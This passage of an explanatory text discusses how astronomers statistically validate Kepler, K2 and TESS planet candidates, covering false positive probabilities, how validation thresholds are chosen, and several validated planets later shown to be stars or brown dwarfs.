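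The shape of the dips caused a similar problem. Morton and Johnson assumed that the Kepler team would have removed V-shaped dips, so their FPPs applied only to dips of other shapes. *Constraining the False Positive Rate for Kepler Planet Candidates with Multi-Color Photometry* (2012) pointed out that two of its targets, with published FPPs of 1% and 3%, had fairly obvious V shapes. The published FPPs therefore did not apply to those two targets.

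A narrower group resembles the candidate more closely but has fewer members from which to estimate a rate. Matching the period and type of star as well would reduce the 91 objects between 10 and 15 Earth radii to a handful. Programs such as vespa avoid this problem by simulating a population for each candidate, but their results then depend on the simulation's assumptions. Díaz and colleagues add that the priors for the explanations and the priors for their properties, such as size and period, must rest on the same stated information about the target. Otherwise, an astronomer could count the same fact twice, for example by picking a prior for shallow dips and then favoring the planet explanation again because the dip is shallow.

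### Why several candidates support one another

One of the most informative ways to group candidates is by whether their star has other candidates. *Almost All of Kepler's Multiple Planet Candidates are Planets* (Lissauer, Marcy and colleagues, 2012) started from a catalogue of 1,199 candidates among 160,171 stars. If candidates fell on stars at random, about 4.5 stars would be expected to have two, from 1,199² / (2 × 160,171). The catalogue had 170 stars with two or more.

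Real planets can produce this excess because they form in systems whose orbits often lie in nearly the same plane. If one planet crosses the star, others are likely to do so too. A background binary is no more likely to lie behind a star with a known planet than behind any other similar star.

About 1 star in 150 in the catalogue had a candidate, but about 1 in 6 of the stars with one candidate had another. The second fraction is 25 times the first, so Lissauer and colleagues multiplied a candidate's odds of being a planet by 25 if its star had one other candidate, and by 50 if it had more. A candidate with an FPP of 20% has odds of 4 to 1. If its star has one other candidate, the odds become 100 to 1 and the FPP falls to just below 1%.

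*Validation of Kepler's Multiple Planet Candidates. II* (Lissauer, Marcy and colleagues, 2014) repeated the argument with a larger and cleaner catalogue. Kepler had searched 190,751 stars, but many were giants or too noisy to reveal planets, so the team used an effective number of 140,016. The lower number makes coincidences more likely, so the estimate is more cautious. The catalogue had 1,303 stars with a single candidate and 420 stars with several, which had 1,054 candidates between them.

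The team assumed that 10% of the single candidates were false, more than other studies suggested. Applying the same 10% to all 1,723 stars with candidates gives about 172 false positives, or one for every 813 stars searched. The expected number of false candidates at stars with several is then:

- About 1,175 stars with one real planet, divided by 813, give 1.45 false positives that share a star with a single planet.
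- The 420 stars with several candidates, divided by 813, give 0.52 false positives that share a star with two or more planets.
- Two false positives at the same star, with no planet, should occur at 0.06 stars and so add 0.13.

The total is 2.1 false candidates out of 1,054, or 0.2%. Most would be single false candidates in systems that also have a real planet, so proving that one candidate is a planet adds little to the statistical case for its neighbours.

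The team tested this reasoning on signals that astronomers had already identified as false. In the list before final screening, 1,017 of the 2,499 signals that were the only one at their star (41%) were known false positives. From that rate, the formulas predicted 24.9 false positives among the 1,167 signals at stars with several. The actual number was 26 (2.2%). The list had biases, since people had made some of the decisions about what to include, but a badly wrong method would have been unlikely to come so close.

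These estimates all depend on independence. Lissauer and colleagues assumed that false positives fall on target stars at random, and that a star with planets is no more likely than any other to show a false positive. Neither assumption is exactly true. Background stars are about 15 times as dense at the edge of Kepler's field nearest the plane of the Milky Way as at the far edge, so background binaries cluster near that plane. The test found six stars with two false positives, while the formula predicted 3.9. Clustering would produce an excess like this, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

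Triple stars are a harder case. If a planet's orbit tends to line up with that of a close pair of stars bound to the same system, seeing the planet transit makes it more likely that the pair will also eclipse. Nobody knew how strong this alignment was, and the team said the resulting error could not be quantified with present knowledge. To validate any of the 1,054 candidates, the team required more than the statistical argument. Among other things, the signal had to come from the target's position and the orbits had to be stable.

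The star KOI-284 shows why stability matters. It had three candidate planets, two of them with periods of 6.18 and 6.42 days. Planets with orbits that close together could not circle the same star for long. Sharp images revealed two nearly identical stars, and the best explanation is that the candidates are real planets, with at least one orbiting each star.

The 2016 catalogue supports the argument only in part. The mean FPP was 2.5 times as high for single candidates as for those in systems with several, even though vespa does not take multiplicity into account. Some of that difference probably reflects size, because giant candidates are rarer in systems with several. The mean of 8.2% for candidates in those systems also looks far too high compared with 0.2%. Undetected timing variations may have inflated some of the 2016 values, and Lissauer and colleagues had excluded V-shaped dips and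 very short periods from their sample. The argument also covers only astronomical false positives, and it is much weaker for the false alarms that can look like small planets in long orbits.

### Is the reasoning circular?

To calculate an FPP, astronomers need to know how common planets are. They work out how common small planets are by counting Kepler's candidates, most of which they accept as planets because their FPPs are low. Morton himself called the need to know how common planets are somewhat paradoxical.

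The validation of Kepler-21b, a planet 1.6 times as wide as the Earth, shows the loop clearly. *Kepler-21b* (2011) counted 99 candidates of similar size among 156,453 stars, corrected for planets that Kepler would have missed, and obtained a planet prior of 9.7 × 10⁻⁴. This was about 370 times the frequency of the remaining false positives, and the team considered that ratio enough to validate the planet. But the 99 candidates were unconfirmed. If nine in ten had been false, the ratio would have been 37 to 1 and the FPP about 2.6%, above the usual 1% threshold.

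Fressin, Torres and colleagues (2013) warned in *The false positive rate of Kepler and the occurrence of planets* that assuming a planet frequency where nobody had measured one "may constitute circular reasoning". They wrote that one could not strictly rule out a false positive rate as high as 90% for Earth-sized candidates.

Morton and Johnson had a partial answer, since their 20% came from velocity measurements and not from Kepler. The lowest rate that the velocity survey allowed was 9%, which would raise their basic FPP from 2% to only about 5%. *Planet Occurrence within 0.25 AU of Solar-type Stars from Kepler* (2011), which used their false positive rates to count planets, argued similarly that the exact planet frequency matters less than the scarcity of false positives. This answer works well for planets the velocity survey could detect, but much less well for Earth-sized ones, whose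 frequency Morton and Johnson had to extrapolate.

Fressin and colleagues approached the same circular problem by estimating the false positives first. They used surveys of stars and a model of the Galaxy to simulate the false positives expected around each Kepler target, and kept those that the telescope would detect and the screening would miss. They subtracted these from the actual list of candidates and treated the rest as planets. Then they corrected for planets that do not pass in front of their stars and for those too small to detect. Some of the false positives were larger planets crossing fainter stars, so the estimates of false positives and planet frequencies depended on each other. The team therefore adjusted the planet frequencies repeatedly until the simulation matched the candidate list.

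"The False Positive Rate of Kepler and the Occurrence of Planets" found that 9.4% of candidates were false positives, including 17.7% of giants and 12.3% of Earth-sized candidates. It also found that about 16.5% of Sun-like stars had an Earth-sized planet with a period of up to 85 days. These estimates largely avoid circularity, because the length of the candidate list is observed and the number of binaries comes from separate surveys. If 90% of the small candidates were false, there would have to be far more binaries than the surveys found, or some other source of signals that the simulation left out. The second possibility is the method's weakness, because signals from any such source would be counted as planets. That would raise the planet prior and make the next candidate look more likely to be a planet than it is.

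It is therefore worth checking how much a validation depends on the planet prior. The invented example in the previous section had an FPP of 0.56%. If planets of that size were ten times rarer, but the dip and the follow-up observations were the same, the planet's prior times likelihood would fall to 3 × 10⁻⁵. The figure for the false positives would stay at 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, so the FPP would rise to 1.7 / 31.7, or 5.4%. Even a 44% cut in the planet prior would raise the FPP to 1%.

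Errors in the other priors tend to be smaller. Morton and Johnson found that uncertainties of 20% in the density of background stars and in the frequencies of suitable binaries and triples changed the FPP by only about 17% of its value. In 2011, by contrast, estimates of the frequency of small planets could plausibly have been wrong by a factor of ten.

Morton's way of handling this was to leave the planet frequency visible in the result:

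FPP = 1 / (1 + f_p P)

Here f_p is the specific occurrence rate, and P is how strongly everything else favours a planet over all the false positives, calculated as if every star had a planet of that size. A reader who distrusts the assumed f_p can substitute another value. For Kepler-19b, raising f_p from 1% to about 6% lowers the FPP from 2.8% to 0.5% without any follow-up observation.

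## Choosing a threshold and deciding what it permits

Astronomers validate a planet candidate when its false positive probability (FPP) falls below a set limit. The best-known limit is 1%. Morton and colleagues called it "clearly an arbitrary choice" and adopted it because others had used it before. *Re-Evaluating Small Long-Period Confirmed Planets From Kepler* also calls the limit arbitrary, but says its purpose is to make a list of validated planets almost as reliable as one from velocity surveys.

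### The limits in use

Astronomers who use BLENDER require an FPP of at most 0.27%, so a planet has to be about 370 times as probable as all the false positives combined. *Validation of small Kepler transiting planet candidates* justifies the stricter limit by the importance of its targets, small planets that might have liquid water. Fifteen of the 18 targets passed. The other three had FPPs between 0.36% and 0.54%, which would have met the 1% limit.

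BLENDER's limit is even stricter than it looks because BLENDER, unlike vespa, counts a larger planet crossing an unseen companion star as a false positive. For these targets, such planets were typically 100 to 1,000 times as common as all other false positives combined.

Giacalone and colleagues based their limits for TRICERATOPS partly on a trial with 68 TESS signals that follow-up had already identified as 28 planets and 40 false positives. Nearly all the planets had an FPP below 50% and a nearby false positive probability (NFPP) below 0.1%, and none of the false positives did. The team called signals that met both limits "likely planets". To validate a planet, they kept the NFPP limit but required an FPP below 1.5%, so that an FPP that rounds to 1% would pass. Among 384 unclassified signals, they found 125 likely planets but validated only 12.

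*275 Candidates and 149 Validated Planets Orbiting Bright Stars in K2 Campaigns* (2018), a catalogue from the Kepler telescope's second mission, set an FPP limit of 0.1% and required candidates to meet other conditions, however low their FPP. A candidate failed if an image showed a companion star or if its spectrum contained light from two stars. Candidates more than eight times as wide as Earth also needed velocity measurements, because an object of that size might be a small star. This last rule followed *Three statistically validated K2 transiting warm Jupiter exoplanets confirmed as low-mass stars* (Shporer, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which showed that three validated planets were in fact stars. One of them had an FPP of about 0.01%, so the 0.1% limit alone would not have excluded it.

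*Validation of TESS exoplanet candidates orbiting solar analogues* (2022) likewise requires more than a low FPP before it gives an object a planet's name. For example, observers must have traced the signal to the target star and measured the dip's shape well.

### How many errors a catalogue should contain

If the FPPs are right, the expected number of errors among the 1,935 planets that Morton and colleagues validated is less than 1,935 × 0.01, or about 19.

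The expected number of false positives is the sum of the individual FPPs. If each false positive counts as 1 and each planet as 0, an object's average count over many similar cases is its FPP, and averages add up even when the objects are related. If the FPPs averaged 0.2%, the catalogue would contain about 4 errors. The team added 0.06% to every FPP to allow for unrecognised contamination by distant stars, so the expected total is at least 1.2. In the K2 catalogue, 149 planets have FPPs below 0.1%, so the expected number of errors among them is less than 0.15.

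The sum does not measure how far the actual number of errors might be from the expected number. If the 19 expected errors occurred independently, the actual number would usually be between about 10 and 28. If instead all 1,935 validations depended on one assumption, with a 1% chance that it was wrong and every object was a false positive, the expected number would still be 19, but the catalogue would contain either no errors or 1,935. Real catalogues fall between these extremes, because their FPPs rely on the same model of the Galaxy and the same estimates of planet frequency.

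### Deriving a threshold from costs

A limit is less arbitrary if it reflects how much harm a mistake would do. Let p be the probability that a claim is false. Let W be what people lose by waiting when the claim is true, and let E be how much worse off they are if they accept a false claim than if they wait.

- Accepting has an expected cost of p × E.
- Waiting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W.

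Accepting is cheaper when pE < (1 − p)W. Rearranged, this gives the rule:

accept if p < W / (W + E)

If an error costs 99 times as much as waiting, the threshold is 1/100. The same rule works for claims made by AI systems, given an error probability. Each limit that astronomers use implies a ratio of costs, whether or not anyone had one in mind:

| Threshold | Where it is used | Implied cost of an error, relative to waiting |
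|---|---|---|
| 50% | "Likely planets" in TRICERATOPS | 1 |
| 1.5% | Validation with TRICERATOPS | 66 |
| 1% | Validation with vespa | 99 |
| 0.27% | Validation with BLENDER | 369 |
| 0.1% | *275 Candidates and 149 Validated Planets Orbiting Bright Stars in K2 Campaigns* | 999 |

In a study of how common planets are, the two errors are often about equally bad. Leaving out a real planet makes the count one too low, and including a false one makes it one too high, so the threshold should be near 50%. Adding up 1 − FPP for every candidate, with no threshold, is better still. If 100 candidates each have an FPP of 30%, about 70 are planets. The sum gives 70, while a 50% threshold would count all 100 and a 1% threshold would count none.

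A strict limit can leave out many likely planets. *Reassessment of Planetary Parameters and Statistical Validation of 187 Kepler Habitable-Zone* (2026) placed 43 planets and candidates in the likely range and only nine in the validated range, too few to improve estimates of planet frequency by much. It recommends including the likely planets too, with information on their reliability and follow-up. False positives do more damage in studies of small groups. For example, two false positives among ten apparent Earth-sized planets would inflate the count by a quarter.

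The losses are different for a single target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that observing a planet's atmosphere takes 30 hours on a space telescope, and that checking the planet first with velocity measurements uses resources equivalent to 3 of those hours. If the planet is real, the check uses up 3 hours, so W = 3. If it is not, skipping the check wastes 30 hours and saves 3, so E = 27. The threshold is 3/30, or 10%. At an FPP of 1%, the expected waste from skipping the check is only 18 minutes. But if other researchers would also lose the equivalent of 300 hours to modelling and corrections after a mistaken result, E rises to 327 and the threshold falls to 0.9%.

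### Populations and single targets

Astronomers disagree about whether validated planets are reliable enough for this second use. Cabrera, Barros and colleagues (2017), in *Disproval of the validated planets K2-78b, K2-82b, and K2-92b*, accepted that validated planets might be good enough for studying large populations. But for studying a single system in detail, they wanted velocity measurements or, at a minimum, other significant independent evidence, such as additional planets or suitable timing variations. Otherwise, they argued, observers risk using telescope time on planets that do not exist.

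*Identification of the Top TESS Objects of Interest for Atmospheric Characterization* (2023), a target list for the James Webb Space Telescope, takes a more favourable view and treats candidates validated at more than 99% as planets. It also describes validation as an "intermediate step" that takes far less time than measuring a mass and helps astronomers decide which candidates deserve velocity measurements. Both sides therefore want those measurements for important targets, but they disagree about what an object should count as until the measurements are made.

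A genuine 1% chance of error wastes little telescope time on average, so that waste does not settle the matter. Cabrera and colleagues have a stronger argument, that the FPPs themselves may be wrong. They found three background binaries among 64 newly validated planets, whose FPPs implied fewer than one error. They attributed the errors to nearby stars that the validation had not properly taken into account, and ruled out a statistical fluctuation. A stricter threshold gives little protection against such an omission, but a velocity measurement can expose it.

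When observers choose individual targets, they also prefer unusual planets, which are more likely than typical ones to be something other than a planet. The errors in a catalogue may therefore be concentrated among the objects that get the most telescope time. Cabrera and colleagues warned that population studies could be biased too, if enough of the "particularly valuable" planets were false.

For a single expensive target, their demand for independent evidence is reasonable if anyone can obtain it. If not, observers should compare their threshold with the actual error rate of earlier validations of similar objects, if they know it, as well as with the calculated FPP.

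### Does a high probability justify an assertion?

Acting as if a planet exists is different from stating that it does. The philosopher Henry Kyburg used the lottery paradox in 1961 to show how a threshold for belief can lead to a false conclusion. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Anyone who accepts every claim with a probability above 99% must therefore accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. Together, these claims imply that no ticket will win, which is false.

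The problem is milder for a catalogue of planets, because the catalogue might contain no errors. If 1,935 planets had independent FPPs of 0.2% each, the chance that all of them were real would be about 2%. An astronomer could accept every entry and still be nearly certain that some entry is wrong. David Makinson described the same situation in his 1965 preface paradox, in which an author believes every statement in a book but apologises in the preface for the errors it must contain.

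Kyburg's own solution was to deny that someone who accepts two claims separately must also accept both together. This matters when an argument combines several validated planets, because the chance that at least one of several claims is false can be as large as the sum of their error probabilities. A theory that depends on five planets, each with an FPP of 0.9%, could have up to a 4.5% chance of including at least one false positive.

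Other philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that people should assert only what they know, and that nobody knows before the draw that a ticket will lose. A third response, associated with Richard Jeffrey, is that people should state the probability of a claim and act on that, instead of accepting the claim. This response is the most useful for a catalogue, because readers need the FPP, not just the word "planet", to apply a different threshold.

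Judith Jarvis Thomson raised a different objection in 1986. Suppose a taxi forces a driver off the road at night. The driver cannot see its colour, but six in ten of the taxis in town that night belonged to the Red Cab company. The probability that a Red Cab was responsible is 60%, which seems to meet the standard of proof in a civil case, yet most people think the company should not have to pay. Thomson explained that the evidence is not individualised. If a witness reported seeing a red taxi, the taxi's colour would have helped to cause that report, whereas the company's share of the taxis has no such causal connection with the accident.

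Some of the evidence for validated planets, like the share of taxis, describes a group and not a particular member of it. Lissauer and colleagues used the presence of several candidates at one star to estimate that about two of 1,054 candidates were errors, but this argument could not identify which ones. Morton and colleagues contrasted such "broad-brush general arguments" with the analysis of individual signals. A steep-sided dip and a shift in a star's velocity are both individualised evidence. The dip qualifies because the object's size helped to produce its shape. For many small planets, however, the frequencies of planets and binaries contribute more to the FPP than the dip does.

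One reply to Thomson is that all evidence is statistical. A witness is worth believing only because witnesses are usually right in similar conditions, and a velocity measurement is worth believing only because instruments of that kind are usually accurate. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argued in 2012 that the two kinds of evidence do differ, in their sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would have been different had the claim been false. If the taxi had been green, the witness would probably have said so, but Red Cab would still have had six taxis in ten. Similarly, if one candidate in a system were really a background binary, its star would still have the other candidates, but the velocity measurements would probably look different.

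Thomson's objection is partly about fairness to a defendant, which doesn't apply to planets, but the point about sensitivity still matters in astronomy. Evidence that would be the same whether or not a claim is true can make the claim very probable, but only if the assumed frequencies are right, and it can't reveal that they are wrong. An astronomer can therefore assert on statistical grounds alone that an object has a 99% probability of being a planet, but to assert that it is a planet, the astronomer needs some evidence that would probably have been different if it were not.

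### When odds become sigmas

Even a correctly calculated probability can mislead if researchers convert it to the wrong scale. Astronomers often state the strength of a result in sigmas, or standard deviations. A 3-sigma result has a p-value of 0.27%, which means that if there were no real effect, chance would produce data at least this extreme 0.27% of the time. This is not the probability that the result is wrong, which also depends on the prior and on how well the rival explanation fits the data. BLENDER's limit is also called "3 sigma", but its 0.27% is a calculated probability that the result is wrong.

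The confusion is common in research on exoplanet atmospheres. To look for a gas, researchers compare a model that includes it with one that does not. The Bayes factor B is the likelihood ratio of the two models. If both were equally probable beforehand, the probability that the model without the gas is right is 1/(1 + B). Many researchers instead convert B to a p-value, and then to sigmas, with a formula that Sellke and other statisticians published in 2001:

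B ≤ −1 / (e p ln p)

Here p is the p-value, e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. The statisticians wanted to show that p-values sound stronger than they are, since a p-value of 5% corresponds to odds of at most 2.5 to 1. In *How to Distinguish between Cloudy Mini-Neptunes and Water/Volatile-Dominated Super-Earths* (2013), Björn Benneke and Sara Seager used the formula in reverse to help colleagues unfamiliar with Bayes factors. Their table equates a Bayes factor of 21 with 3 sigma. Odds of 21 to 1 leave a 4.5% chance of error, which would fail every limit for validating a planet, but a reader may take 3 sigma to mean a 0.3% chance.

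Benneke later joined in criticising the practice. Kipping and Benneke (2025), in *Exoplaneteers Keep Overestimating Sigma Significances*, urged researchers to stop converting Bayes factors to sigmas and report the odds instead. Their main example was a claim of 3-sigma evidence for dimethyl sulfide or a related gas on the planet K2-18b. On Earth, dimethyl sulfide comes mostly from living things, so the claim attracted wide attention. A press release gave a 0.3% probability that the observations had occurred by chance. The Bayes factors were between 17.5 and 68, which, with even prior odds, imply a 1.4% to 5.4% probability that the model without the gases is right.

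Thorngren, Sing and Mukherjee (2025), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance*, agreed that the conversion should stop but disputed the explanation. Kipping and Benneke had said that it gives the highest possible number of sigmas. Thorngren and colleagues replied that it would give the lowest, and the algebra supports them. If a p-value of 0.3% allows a Bayes factor of at most 21, then a Bayes factor of 21 requires a p-value of 0.3% or less, which is at least 3 sigma. They argued that the real problem is that atmosphere models do not meet the formula's assumptions, so it sets neither an upper nor a lower limit. On one artificial dataset, the conversion gave a p-value of 0.0013%, while two standard tests gave 2% and 3%.

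The odds still depend on assumptions. When Thorngren and colleagues used much wider priors for the same artificial data, the Bayes factor fell from 2,465 to 9.9, although the fitted values hardly changed. They recommended checking Bayes factors against measures that depend less on the priors. They also warned that astronomers who use the conversion to plan for a 3-sigma detection will request too little telescope time.

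Researchers still convert Bayes factors to sigmas despite the criticism, though some now add a warning. *Ground-based Atmospheric Characterization of Super-Earth L 98-59 d at High Spectral Resolution* (2026) treats the converted value as an upper bound and reports Bayes factors beside it. *Atmospheric retrieval evidence for water isotopologue HDO on exoplanet WASP-39b* (2026) describes the conversion as common and states that the formula was never meant to be inverted, but still gives its results in sigmas.

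## Validated planets that turned out to be stars

Between 2017 and 2024, astronomers showed that more than a dozen validated planets were not planets. Most were small stars or pairs of stars eclipsing each other. A few were brown dwarfs, which lie between planets and stars in mass. All these objects had been given false positive probabilities (FPPs) below 1%, often far below. In most cases the calculation had run as intended but used incorrect information about, for example, the size of the star or where the light came from.

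### Six errors in one catalogue

The first six came from a single paper, *197 Candidates and 104 Validated Planets in K2's First Five Fields* (Crossfield, Ciardi and colleagues, 2016). The team searched the first year of data from K2, the Kepler telescope's second mission. They took sharp images of 164 candidate systems and spectra of many of the stars, ran vespa on the candidates, and validated 104 planets with an FPP below 1%. In 2017, Shporer and colleagues overturned three of these, and Cabrera and colleagues overturned another three.

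| Validated planet | Stated FPP | What it is | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-51b | About 0.1% | Star of 0.146 solar masses | Radius of the host star too small |
| K2-67b | About 0.1% | Star of 0.161 solar masses | Radius of the host star too small; secondary eclipse missed |
| K2-76b | About 0.01% | Star of 0.094 solar masses | Same size as a giant planet; wrong period |
| K2-78b | Below 0.31% | Eclipsing binary near the target | Source outside the sharp image |
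| K2-82b | Below 0.059% | Eclipsing binary near the target | Source outside the sharp image; secondary eclipse missed |
| K2-92b | Below 0.12% | Eclipsing binary 15 arcseconds away | Source outside the sharp image |

Both teams found the mistakes while pursuing other goals. Shporer and colleagues were trying to measure the masses of giant planets with orbital periods longer than about ten days, and Cabrera and colleagues were looking for small planets whose atmospheres a ground-based telescope might be able to study.

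### Stars of the wrong size

The velocity measurements showed conclusively that the first three were stars. Their host stars moved back and forth by 9 to 13 kilometres per second, while a planet of Jupiter's mass in any of these orbits would have moved its star by less than 0.1 kilometres per second.

For K2-51b and K2-67b, the main error was in the size of the host star. A transit gives only the ratio of the companion's radius to the star's, so underestimating the star's radius by 20%, as happened in both cases, makes the companion's radius 20% too small as well. For K2-51b, the measured ratio was also 15% too small, so the calculated radius was only 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 times the true value. The catalogue therefore listed an object 1.7 times as wide as Jupiter at about 1.2 times Jupiter's width, an ordinary size for a giant planet.

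Shporer and colleagues traced the error to the program that estimates a star's size by fitting models of stars to its spectrum and brightness in several colours. For both stars, the best model fitted the data badly and contradicted some of the measurements. They blamed poor brightness data whose stated uncertainties were too small. Anyone who looked at a plot of the fit or calculated how good it was could have seen the problem without new observations.

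K2-67b also had a secondary eclipse that the validation missed. In an elongated orbit the companion's speed varies, so the secondary eclipse can last longer or shorter than the transit. Crossfield and colleagues had searched the whole orbit for a second dip, but they assumed it would last as long as the transit, when it should last 1.69 times as long. Shporer and colleagues allowed for the difference and found a dip of 0.056%, at least ten times as deep as a planet or brown dwarf would produce. The signal was only about three times its uncertainty, but they thought detecting it would have been enough to classify the companion as a star immediately. The same search found no secondary eclipse for K2-51b or K2-76b.

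### Why a transit cannot identify K2-76b

K2-76b had the lowest FPP of the six, and a more careful look at the same data would have helped least in its case. It has 99 times the mass of Jupiter but only 0.89 times its width. From about one Jupiter mass up to the lightest stars, an object's radius stays close to Jupiter's because the stronger gravity that comes with more mass compresses the gas. The radius begins to rise clearly only among heavier stars.

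A star of this size therefore blocks the same amount of light as a giant planet, about 0.6% here. It also takes just as long to cross the edge of the disc and leaves the same flat floor in the dip. The companion's mass affects the timing of a transit only slightly, through Kepler's third law:

(a/R₁)³ = G P² (M₁ + M₂) / (4π² R₁³)

- a is the distance between the two bodies, and P is the period.
- M₁ and R₁ are the mass and radius of the host star.
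- M₂ is the mass of the companion, and G is the gravitational constant.

If the companion is the small star rather than a planet, the total mass is about 10% higher, which raises the ratio a/R₁ by about 3% and makes the transit about 3% shorter. The radius of this host star is uncertain by 3–5%, and an elongated orbit can change the duration by more than that, so nobody could infer the companion's mass from the duration.

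The one remaining difference is that a star emits its own light, but this star is so faint that Shporer and colleagues could only show that any secondary eclipse was shallower than 0.01%. When the dip and the search for eclipses fit both a giant planet and a very small star, the FPP depends mostly on how common each is in such orbits. The catalogue also listed K2-76b with twice its true period, which may have distorted the calculation further.

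Two velocity measurements, from spectra taken at suitable points in the orbit, would have settled whether the companion was a planet or a star. This star's velocity varies by 8.7 kilometres per second in each direction, and a precision of 0.1 kilometres per second is modest for planet hunting. Many validations use a single spectrum, which cannot show that a star's velocity is changing.

Crossfield and colleagues also estimated in the catalogue that 54% of their candidates at least eight times as wide as the Earth were false positives, and K2-76b is about ten times as wide. That rate was a good reason to measure the masses of giant candidates before accepting them as planets, but it could not serve as a prior for K2-76b, because it came from the same FPPs and included objects much larger than any planet.

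### Stars outside the picture

The validations of K2-78b, K2-82b and K2-92b failed for another reason. To measure a star's brightness, astronomers add up the light in a group of pixels called an aperture. Some apertures in this survey reached as far as 20 arcseconds, while the sharp images covered a much smaller area around each target. A star between the edge of the image and the edge of the aperture could add light to the measurement without appearing in any image.

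K2-92b was validated as a planet 2.6 times as wide as the Earth, based on a 0.03% dip in its star's light every 0.70 days. Cabrera and colleagues measured the star again with apertures of different sizes. If the target itself dims, a larger aperture makes the dip shallower because it lets in more light from elsewhere. The dip instead grew to about 0.4%, so its source had to be near the edge of the aperture. They found a faint star 15 arcseconds away that loses 35% of its light in eclipse. This star is about one ninetieth as bright as the target, so its eclipse should produce a dip of about 35%/90, or 0.39%, which matches the dip in the largest aperture. The smaller aperture had caught less than a tenth of the neighbour's light, so the deep stellar eclipse looked like the transit of a small planet.

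Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Alternate dips had different depths, a sign of an eclipsing binary with a period of 1.4 days, and the centre of the light moved in step with the dips. Another team had already noticed the odd depths in 2016 and had suggested stellar variability, clouds of debris or a comet as possible explanations.

The signal attributed to K2-78b came from a star about 4 magnitudes fainter than the target, or one fortieth as bright, with eclipses 10% deep. The signal attributed to K2-82b came from a binary to the north that was much brighter than the target. The target was a red dwarf 0.17 times as wide as the Sun, so a dip of 2% suggested a planet 2.6 times as wide as the Earth. The binary's light curve has a clear secondary eclipse 62% of the way round the orbit, and Cabrera and colleagues could not tell why the validation had ignored it.

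Crossfield and colleagues had used a version of the aperture test. When an image showed a second star, they remeasured the target with an aperture one pixel in radius to find out which star was dimming. Because they chose candidates for this test from the images, it could not detect a star outside the images.

### How unlikely are six errors in 104?

If each of 104 planets has a 1% chance of being false, the list should contain about one error. If the errors are independent, the probability of six or more is

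1 − Σ C(104, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(104 − k), summed over k from 0 to 5

where C(104, k) is the number of ways to choose k planets out of 104. The result is about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,500.

This understates the problem, because 1% was the upper limit for each planet. If the FPPs had averaged 0.2%, the probability of six or more errors would have been about 1 in 12 million. Fifty-seven of the 104 planets were in systems with several planets, where false positives are rare. If all six errors were among the other 47, about one in eight of those was false.

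Six is the minimum number of errors, since neither team checked the whole list, and any they missed would make the discrepancy worse. But six cannot be converted into an error rate for the remaining planets, because the teams did not choose their targets at random. One team looked at giants, which are especially likely to be false, and the other looked more closely at objects that seemed suspicious. The remaining 98 could contain several more errors or none.

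The figure also cannot be applied to other catalogues, because this one draws attention for the six errors people found in it. If astronomers had published 20 lists of the same length, and each entry independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one list contained six or more errors would be about 1.3%.

The weakest assumption is that the errors are independent. Three of them came from the same gap between image and aperture, and two came from the same kind of bad fit. So the 0.07% probability is strong evidence against 104 separate risks of 1% each, but much weaker evidence of how often validation fails in general.

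### Stricter checks after 2017

*275 Candidates and 149 Validated Planets Orbiting Bright Stars* (Mayo, Vanderburg and colleagues, 2018) examined the six cases before validating planets from K2. It points out that vespa does not check for a companion star in the aperture, a blended spectrum or a secondary eclipse, and assumes its user has already ruled them out.

Besides applying the 0.1% FPP limit and the rule about giants described earlier, they compared each signal in several apertures and looked for secondary eclipses throughout the orbit. They also used brightness measurements from a single survey, because mismatches between surveys might have caused the bad fits. They concluded that the aperture test would have caught two of the background binaries, and that their data processing and eclipse search would have caught K2-82b.

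They also compared the timing of every candidate with that of known eclipsing binaries. If a candidate dims at the same moments as a binary elsewhere in the field, the binary is probably the source. They rejected two candidates this way. One of the binaries was about 2,000 arcseconds from the target, slightly more than the width of the full Moon. Its signal had leaked along a column of the camera's detector, so no image of the target's surroundings could have revealed the binary.

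### Kepler planets that grew

The planet sizes in the original Kepler catalogue also depended on estimates of star size, and many of those estimates changed when the Gaia space telescope measured the stars' distances. If a star is farther away than astronomers thought, it must give out more light to look as bright as it does. At a given temperature, a star that gives out more light is larger, so its companion must also be larger than they thought.

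*Revisiting Kepler Transiting Systems* (Niraula, Shporer and colleagues, 2022) compared old and new radii for the stars with accepted Kepler planets. About 3.5% of the old radii were wrong by more than a factor of two. Most of the stars beyond about 4,000 light years were larger than listed in the old catalogue. With the new radii, four planets that Morton and colleagues had validated in 2016 appeared much too big to be planets.

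| Object | Radius of host star in 2016 (Sun = 1) | Revised radius of host star | Revised radius of companion (Jupiter = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler-854b | 1.25 | 2.56 | 3.0 |
| Kepler-840b | 1.06 | 1.73 | 2.5 |
| Kepler-699b | 0.78 | 1.71 | 2.8 |
| Kepler-747b | 0.78 | 3.20 | 1.8 |

Strong heating can make a giant planet swell, so a large radius does not prove that an object is a star. There was more evidence in Kepler's data for two of the four. The gravity of Kepler-854b stretches its host star into an egg shape, so the star looks brighter twice per orbit, when its long side faces the Earth. This variation was 0.35%, while a planet rarely causes more than 0.02%. A variation this large implies a companion of at least about 100 Jupiter masses. The original validation had not used this test, though the data already existed.

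Kepler-840b has a secondary eclipse about 0.11% deep. A planet would have to reflect 137% of the starlight reaching it to produce an eclipse that deep with reflected light. If the light is heat instead, the object is about 1,000 degrees hotter than its star could make it. Kepler-699b had neither kind of evidence, but it orbits too far from its star for heating to explain its size. Niraula and colleagues considered Kepler-747b only a possible error, because its revised radius is less extreme and they found no clear secondary eclipse.

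In *Characterization of low-mass companions to Kepler objects of interest observed with APOGEE-N*, Cañas, Bender and colleagues (2023) measured velocities with a spectrograph that can observe up to 300 stars at once. They observed about 1,600 Kepler signals, including 714 listed as confirmed planets, typically 19 times each. They reported that eight of the supposed planets were too massive to be planets. Seven were still on the official list in June 2022, including Kepler-699b and Kepler-840b. The eighth appears to be KOI-242.01, which some of the same astronomers had already shown in 2018 was not a planet.

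One of the eight, Kepler-494b, is a brown dwarf rather than a star, with about 37 times the mass of Jupiter. Another, Kepler-807b, has about 78 Jupiter masses and could be either a heavy brown dwarf or a very light star. Both exceed the NASA archive's limit of 30 Jupiter masses for a planet.

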